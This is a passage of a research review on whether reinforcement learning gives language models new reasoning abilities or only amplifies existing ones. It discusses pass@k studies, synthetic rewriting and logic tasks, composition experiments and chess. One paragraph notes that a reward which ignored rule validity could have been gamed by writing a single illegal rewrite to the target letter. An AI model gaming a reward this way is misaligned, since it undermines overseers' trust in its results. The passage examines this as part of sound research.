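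Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger gain. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it 9.8 points above the starting models. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. The method resembles priming, and the new solutions came partly from the teacher. The result is evidence that a few demonstrations can enable a model to learn from a reward, but not that the model could have made the same gains from the reward alone.

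Of the 2026 studies, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues) comes closest to testing decomposition. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches in each attempt, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The gap grew with the number of attempts.

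However, the numbers are small. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time. It also gained five and lost one on questions whose two searches are independent, which fits poorly with Zhai and colleagues' claim that the expansion is specific to sequential searches. They found that most of the improvement came from how the model used the documents rather than what it searched for. If so, the model did not become much better at choosing the next subgoal.

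### Conditions that separate the camps

| Condition | Base model tends to catch up | Trained model tends to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already writes full solutions, like Qwen 2.5 | Often makes no real attempt, like Mistral-Small-24B |
| Task | Mathematics, which it has practised heavily | Some unfamiliar puzzles, and possibly multi-step searches |
| Training problems | Many passes over problems it can already solve | Problems just out of reach, especially with demonstrations |
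| Scoring | A correct final answer is enough | The reasoning must also be valid |
| Attempts | Hundreds or thousands | 64 or 128 |

These studies differ in several ways at once, so the table lists possible causes without isolating any of them. It has no row for training length because the effect of length seems to depend on the training problems. Longer runs on a small fixed set of problems narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. ProRL's longer run on more varied tasks produced some lasting gains, but still more losses than gains.

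### Why pass@k reveals little about decomposition

Suppose a solution needs six choices of subgoal and the base model makes each one correctly 10 per cent of the time. It then writes the complete solution once in a million attempts, and its pass@1,024 is about 0.1 per cent. If training on easier problems raises each choice to 70 per cent, the model writes the complete solution 0.7^6, or 12 per cent, of the time. This would count as a new ability under the sampling test, even though the base model could already make each choice correctly and only rarely made all six correctly in one attempt.

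If the problem needed only three such choices, the base model would solve it once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@1,024 would be 64 per cent. The same training would then usually appear to amplify an existing solution. The test result therefore depends on how many choices a problem needs, even when the model learns the same thing in both cases. The theoretical limit on sampling complete responses does not rule out this kind of assembly.

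Like accuracy, pass@k cannot distinguish planning from execution. In the problem about the town's residents, the base model's first attempt had the right formula and failed only because of an addition error. A higher pass@k after training might mean only that such errors had become rarer.

An unchanged pass@k is just as ambiguous, since a model could switch from trial and error to planning and still solve the same problems. Some of the base model's rare successes already contain plans. In another AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print, the base model has to count the ways to fill a grid with digits so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. It turns the totals into equations, reduces them to the condition that three digits add up to 8, and counts 45 possibilities. This shows that the base model can break down this problem, but a score based only on final answers would be the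 same if it had found 45 by trying every grid.

To tell whether training assembled a solution from existing pieces, researchers need to know which pieces the base model had and check each step the trained model takes. They can do both in the artificial rewriting system of Abdulsalam and colleagues, where the base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts.

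## Models trained from scratch on known data

Abdulsalam and colleagues wrote a program that generates all the data their model trains on before reinforcement learning. They therefore know which kinds of step that data contains, whereas outsiders can only guess what Qwen or DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on. Other groups have trained small models on known data in arithmetic, school mathematics and chess.

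### Elementary steps and a length limit

The rewriting system has an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter expands into one to three fixed strings of two to six letters. No two letters share a string, so each string contracts back into exactly one letter. Suppose the rules let "dff" become b, "ae" become c and "bc" become a. The word "dffae" then shrinks to a single letter in three elementary steps:

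> dffae → bae → bc → a

A small transformer, about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B, learned from random chains of 5 to 50 expansions and contractions. For each step, it learned to write the old word, the rule and the new word. The chains had no target word and contained only elementary steps.

The model was then trained with GRPO to reduce a word to a single letter. A program had produced each word by expanding that letter several times. The reward was 1 if the final letter was right and each line started from the word that ended the previous line, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the rewrites followed the rules. Answers were limited to 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest solution in elementary steps fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on up to level 5. The training problems came from levels 1 to 3.

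Before GRPO, the model made 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, with 16 problems at each of five levels. It solved 17.5 per cent of the problems: ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. All of the approximately 33,000 attempts at levels 4 and 5 failed, so the average chance of success per attempt there was probably below one in 11,000. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at these two levels within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on either.

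Even at level 1, the base model missed six of the 16 problems, all of which have a short enough solution. The model had learned the steps in pretraining but had not been trained to work toward a single letter, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to do that.

### Joining two steps

Elementary steps alone cannot solve a problem above level 1 within the limit, so the model has to find something shorter. It learned to write *macro steps*, single valid steps that do the work of several elementary ones. If "ae" becomes c and "bc" becomes a, then "bae" becomes "bc" and then a. The macro step goes from "bae" to a in one line, and "bc" never appears. The model also learned *parallel steps*, which carry out two unrelated contractions at once, such as "dffae" to "bc". If there were room for only two lines, either shortcut would solve the problem above:

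> dffae → bae → a
>
> dffae → bc → a

Because the rules are known, a program can classify every rewrite as elementary, macro, parallel or *spurious* (rule-breaking). Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of elementary steps. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook elementary ones around iteration 12,500, while parallel steps came later. By the end, most of the macro steps in the model's answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model had built up a stock of shortcuts rather than finding a new one by luck each time.

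This order resembles the two-phase account of Wang, Xu and colleagues, in which execution becomes reliable before planning becomes more varied. The evidence is firmer here because a program checked each step against the rules instead of inferring the step's function from a phrase.

When the model was fine-tuned on its own correct answers, its scores rose faster at first but then levelled off. This method also found some macro steps but produced far more spurious ones. Trying more shortcuts therefore does not explain GRPO's advantage. GRPO also penalises whatever is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, as derived earlier.

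According to the paper's main text, the model is given only the word, but an appendix says it is also given the target letter. If it was, it could have earned the reward every time by writing one illegal rewrite straight to that letter. The low rate of spurious steps after GRPO suggests that the model was not given the target, or that it rarely took this shortcut.

### What the pretraining had to contain

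The researchers then changed the pretraining chains by giving contractions extra weight when the program chose the next step at random. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the program picks the contraction 25 per cent of the time at a weight of 1 and 57 per cent of the time at a weight of 4, the usual setting. A higher weight makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another.

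The model never reliably learned macro or parallel steps during GRPO with low weights, but with higher weights it learned them sooner and used them more. Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested whether the number of contractions or their order mattered by making chains with about as many contractions as at a weight of 2, but more scattered. The model trained on these behaved much like the one trained at a weight of 1, so it evidently needed training chains with contractions in unbroken runs.

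This test separates the three accounts of where a behaviour comes from, and the result fits the composed account best. The model needed examples of the full procedure, but not of the macro steps that shorten it. The elicited account fits nearly as well, because a run that goes from "bae" to "bc" to "a" differs from the macro step only by including the middle word. GRPO can only have strengthened macro steps that the model sampled, and the researchers do not report how often the base model made them by accident.

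### Shortcuts in a language model

In the rewriting system, each macro step is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised the ones that earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on circuits of logic gates, where an elementary step removes one gate. For example, the circuit A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) has two gates. Since ⊕ is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, B ⊕ B is always false and the whole circuit always equals A. A macro step goes directly from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

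The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model on single-gate steps to teach it what each gate does. With up to 1,024 attempts, this model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a 128-token limit, but few that did not. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. All 57 solutions contained at least one macro step, and an exact check found no invalid steps.

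Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by repeating a string. The table shows how often it correctly used four simplifications on test circuits where they applied. None of these simplifications appeared in the fine-tuning examples. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Simplification | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
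| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Like the first two, the third simplification removes a part of the expression that has a constant value. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it.

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data is not public, so the model may have recognised the disguised gates and recalled how to simplify them. But the fourth simplification is a standard textbook law of logic, and a model recalling logic from pretraining would probably have used it at least once. Qwen3-4B never did, which is modest evidence that it built the other simplifications from the steps it had been taught.

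### Macro steps and subgoals

A model that learns macro steps is learning to merge steps rather than to state subgoals. A judge looking for subgoals would find fewer signs of them in the merged trace, because it omits the intermediate result. These experiments are good evidence that a reward for correct answers can produce a procedure that the base model almost never completed, but they are only indirect evidence about decomposition. A macro step is like a lemma, which lets a person plan in larger pieces, but nobody tested whether the model planned with its macro steps.

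The length limit also created the pressure to merge steps. If the limit had been twice as long, elementary steps could have solved many of the problems for the same reward. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero tens of thousands of tokens, so that model was under much less pressure to shorten its procedures and had more room to write out intermediate goals.

Countdown is more closely related to decomposition. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller tasks. In (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, for example, one branch makes 5 and a larger branch makes 8. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produce trees of unfamiliar shapes, so they were reusing the smaller tasks in new arrangements.

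The models learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deep and lopsided ones. They continued to do poorly on trees whose larger branch is on the right, such as 4 × (3 + (30 − 25)). If a model writes this expression from left to right, it has to write "4 ×" before it has computed the 8. A subgoal like "I need 8 from the other three" would help most in this case, so the weakness suggests that the models were better at combining results they already had than at working towards one they still needed. This is an inference from the shapes of the trees, since the analysis does not depend on stated subgoals.

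### Composing functions the model already knows

The best-known experiment on composition uses functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns "tac" into "tacc". Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first made sure that a language model could apply each function separately, then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by predicting the next token had none of these effects.

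This supports the composed account, but Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment began with a large pretrained model, whose pretraining data may have included many examples of composition. Reinforcement learning might then have brought out an existing general tendency to use one result as the input to the next step, rather than teaching it. The transfer to another task is equally consistent with both explanations.

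*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a later experiment with a different outcome. A model learned two kinds of calculation and then trained on chains of three to five of them. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains when the model's fine-tuning data had included chains of two. It brought no improvement when the data had included no chains, even though the model could do every calculation separately.

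The gap between practice and training problems could explain much of this conflict. A model that has never linked two calculations will almost never complete three to five in a row, so it earns almost no reward. Qu's experiment with rotated digits failed in two of three models, apparently for the same reason. Including chains of two calculations in the reinforcement learning itself would test this explanation, because the model might then learn to complete longer chains without any demonstration.

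In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed both. Their training contained no problems that combined the skills, whereas Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model for combining them, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Practising skills separately does not seem to be enough for a model to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills did much less for the combined tasks.

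The benefit of training on combinations also appears in larger models and ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3 per cent when trained on the original problems and 69.4 per cent when trained on the pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.5 and 78.4 per cent.

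In all these tasks, though, the question gives the decomposition. Anyone who reads g(f(x)) knows that f comes first, and a chained problem presents its parts in order. A model can improve a lot at such tasks without getting better at choosing subgoals.

### When one inherited format takes over

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for the elicited account from models with known training data. The researchers pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM solves problems in short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code but in a recognisably different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. The researchers could therefore tell which collection the model was imitating in each answer.

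The models were then trained on GSM8K's school word problems with a reward for correct answers. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model previously trained on all three collections was writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs. Its accuracy rose most during this switch. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training, as one would expect if it had stopped using other ways of solving the problems.

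A format could take over even when another was more common at the start. In one run, 62 per cent of the model's answers initially imitated OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 per cent TinyGSM, yet TinyGSM took over. A less accurate format could also take over. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the answers started out in similar proportions and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and overall accuracy fell.

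The outcome also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same three collections switched to prose, although prose had been its rarest format and TinyGSM programs its most accurate. Simple selection cannot explain this, because a format that is both rarer and less accurate should become less common. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer in prose. If so, its prose solutions may have improved faster during training than its programs did, and each format's initial accuracy would be a poor predictor of the outcome.

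Reinforcement learning could make subgoals more common even if they don't help the model solve problems. If solutions in a successful format begin with a plan, the model will state many more plans as it uses that format more often. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen with features that can hardly affect the answer. In a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, the programs became more uniform during reinforcement learning, down to the type of quotation mark around their comments.

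After training on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter models also did better on MATH-500, which is harder. One model's score rose from 33.4 to 43.6 per cent. A change of format may account for some of this, but the model trained on TinyGSM alone, which had no other collection to switch from, also improved, from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent.

### Problems slightly longer than those in pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (ICML 2026) that both sides are right about different problems. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the final result were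 right.

GRPO improved pass@1 on problems of the familiar length but never improved pass@128, regardless of which problems it trained on. On longer problems, the results depended heavily on the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model hardly ever solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard worked less well.

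This explains the main disagreement about pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which Qwen had already been heavily trained on, while Yuan and colleagues tested combinations that were new to the model. It also explains why *Echo Chamber* found so little that was new. TinyGSM's 12.3 million solutions were generated from GSM8K and a related dataset, so the models had already been trained on almost the same problems that were later used for reinforcement learning.

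In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue presented problems in two settings. The models saw problems of every length in one setting, but only problems with two operations in the other. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, GRPO failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1 per cent, GRPO succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed to see only the basic operations in the second setting, not a long solution. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, so the model still saw many examples from that setting.

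They also compared GRPO with mid-training on worked solutions, using equal compute. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, a lot of mid-training and a little GRPO gave the best pass@1. For longer problems, spending more of the compute on GRPO worked better. Worked solutions seem to have taught problems like the ones they covered more efficiently, while practice with a reward did more to extend the skill to longer problems.

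These problems require something closer to decomposition than the string functions do, because the model has to work out which quantities it needs and in what order. Each step in the published solution names a quantity before calculating it, which is a simple form of subgoal setting. But the model had already learned to write this way in pretraining, and GRPO training led it to write longer chains of such steps. One could pretrain a model on the same solutions without the names and see whether it starts naming quantities during GRPO.

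### Chess moves that were nearly absent

In chess, researchers can follow a single choice through every stage of training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Its reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves.

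On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it often raised correct moves with probabilities below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices. In one example, the pretrained model gave about 95 per cent of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but still gave little to the right one, which became the model's first choice during GRPO.

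"Nearly absent" is a much weaker condition here than in the rewriting system. A move with a probability of 4 per cent appears at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so GRPO has plenty of chances to reinforce it. These discoveries are close to what the elicited account predicts, although before GRPO training the model could still have had almost no chance of solving a puzzle that needs several unlikely moves in a row.

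GRPO also made wrong moves more likely on the harder puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose. To test whether training had only made one model's most likely moves even more likely, Shen and colleagues raised its earlier move probabilities to a power and rescaled them. The best fit after 750 steps explained only about 17 per cent of the change. Training had reordered the moves in different ways on different puzzles.

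In their written searches, the models came to consider more and better candidate moves, but they still rarely found continuations longer than five moves. Plans in chess usually depend on such continuations, so the models seem to have improved more at proposing and choosing moves than at planning several moves ahead.

### How far the results carry over

Whether they describe the outcome as composition or amplification, these studies agree that it depends on pretraining. The model must know the basic operations and succeed sometimes, so that it has successes to learn from. The studies differ on how much of the full procedure it must have seen. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, word problems with two operations were enough, but the models had seen long solutions in another setting. In the rewriting system, scattered contractions were not enough, and in *Select and Improve* the model needed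 examples of short chains.

Some of the patterns also appear in ordinary language models. Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted human games better, scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They saw the same relationship in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The circuit experiment and *Composition-RL* suggest that larger models can also learn shortcuts and longer chains when rewarded for the final answer.

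The numbers are much less likely to carry over. A threshold of 1 per cent or a crossover at iteration 12,500 depends on the task, the size of the model and the training settings. The chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and Shen and colleagues warn against treating their proportions as predictions for language models.

The largest difference is that the rewriting system contained no macro steps, so the model had to assemble them, whereas ordinary pretraining text contains many complete examples of people stating a subgoal and then pursuing it. A large model may be just as able to assemble this habit from pieces, but it seldom has to, because it can start from those examples.
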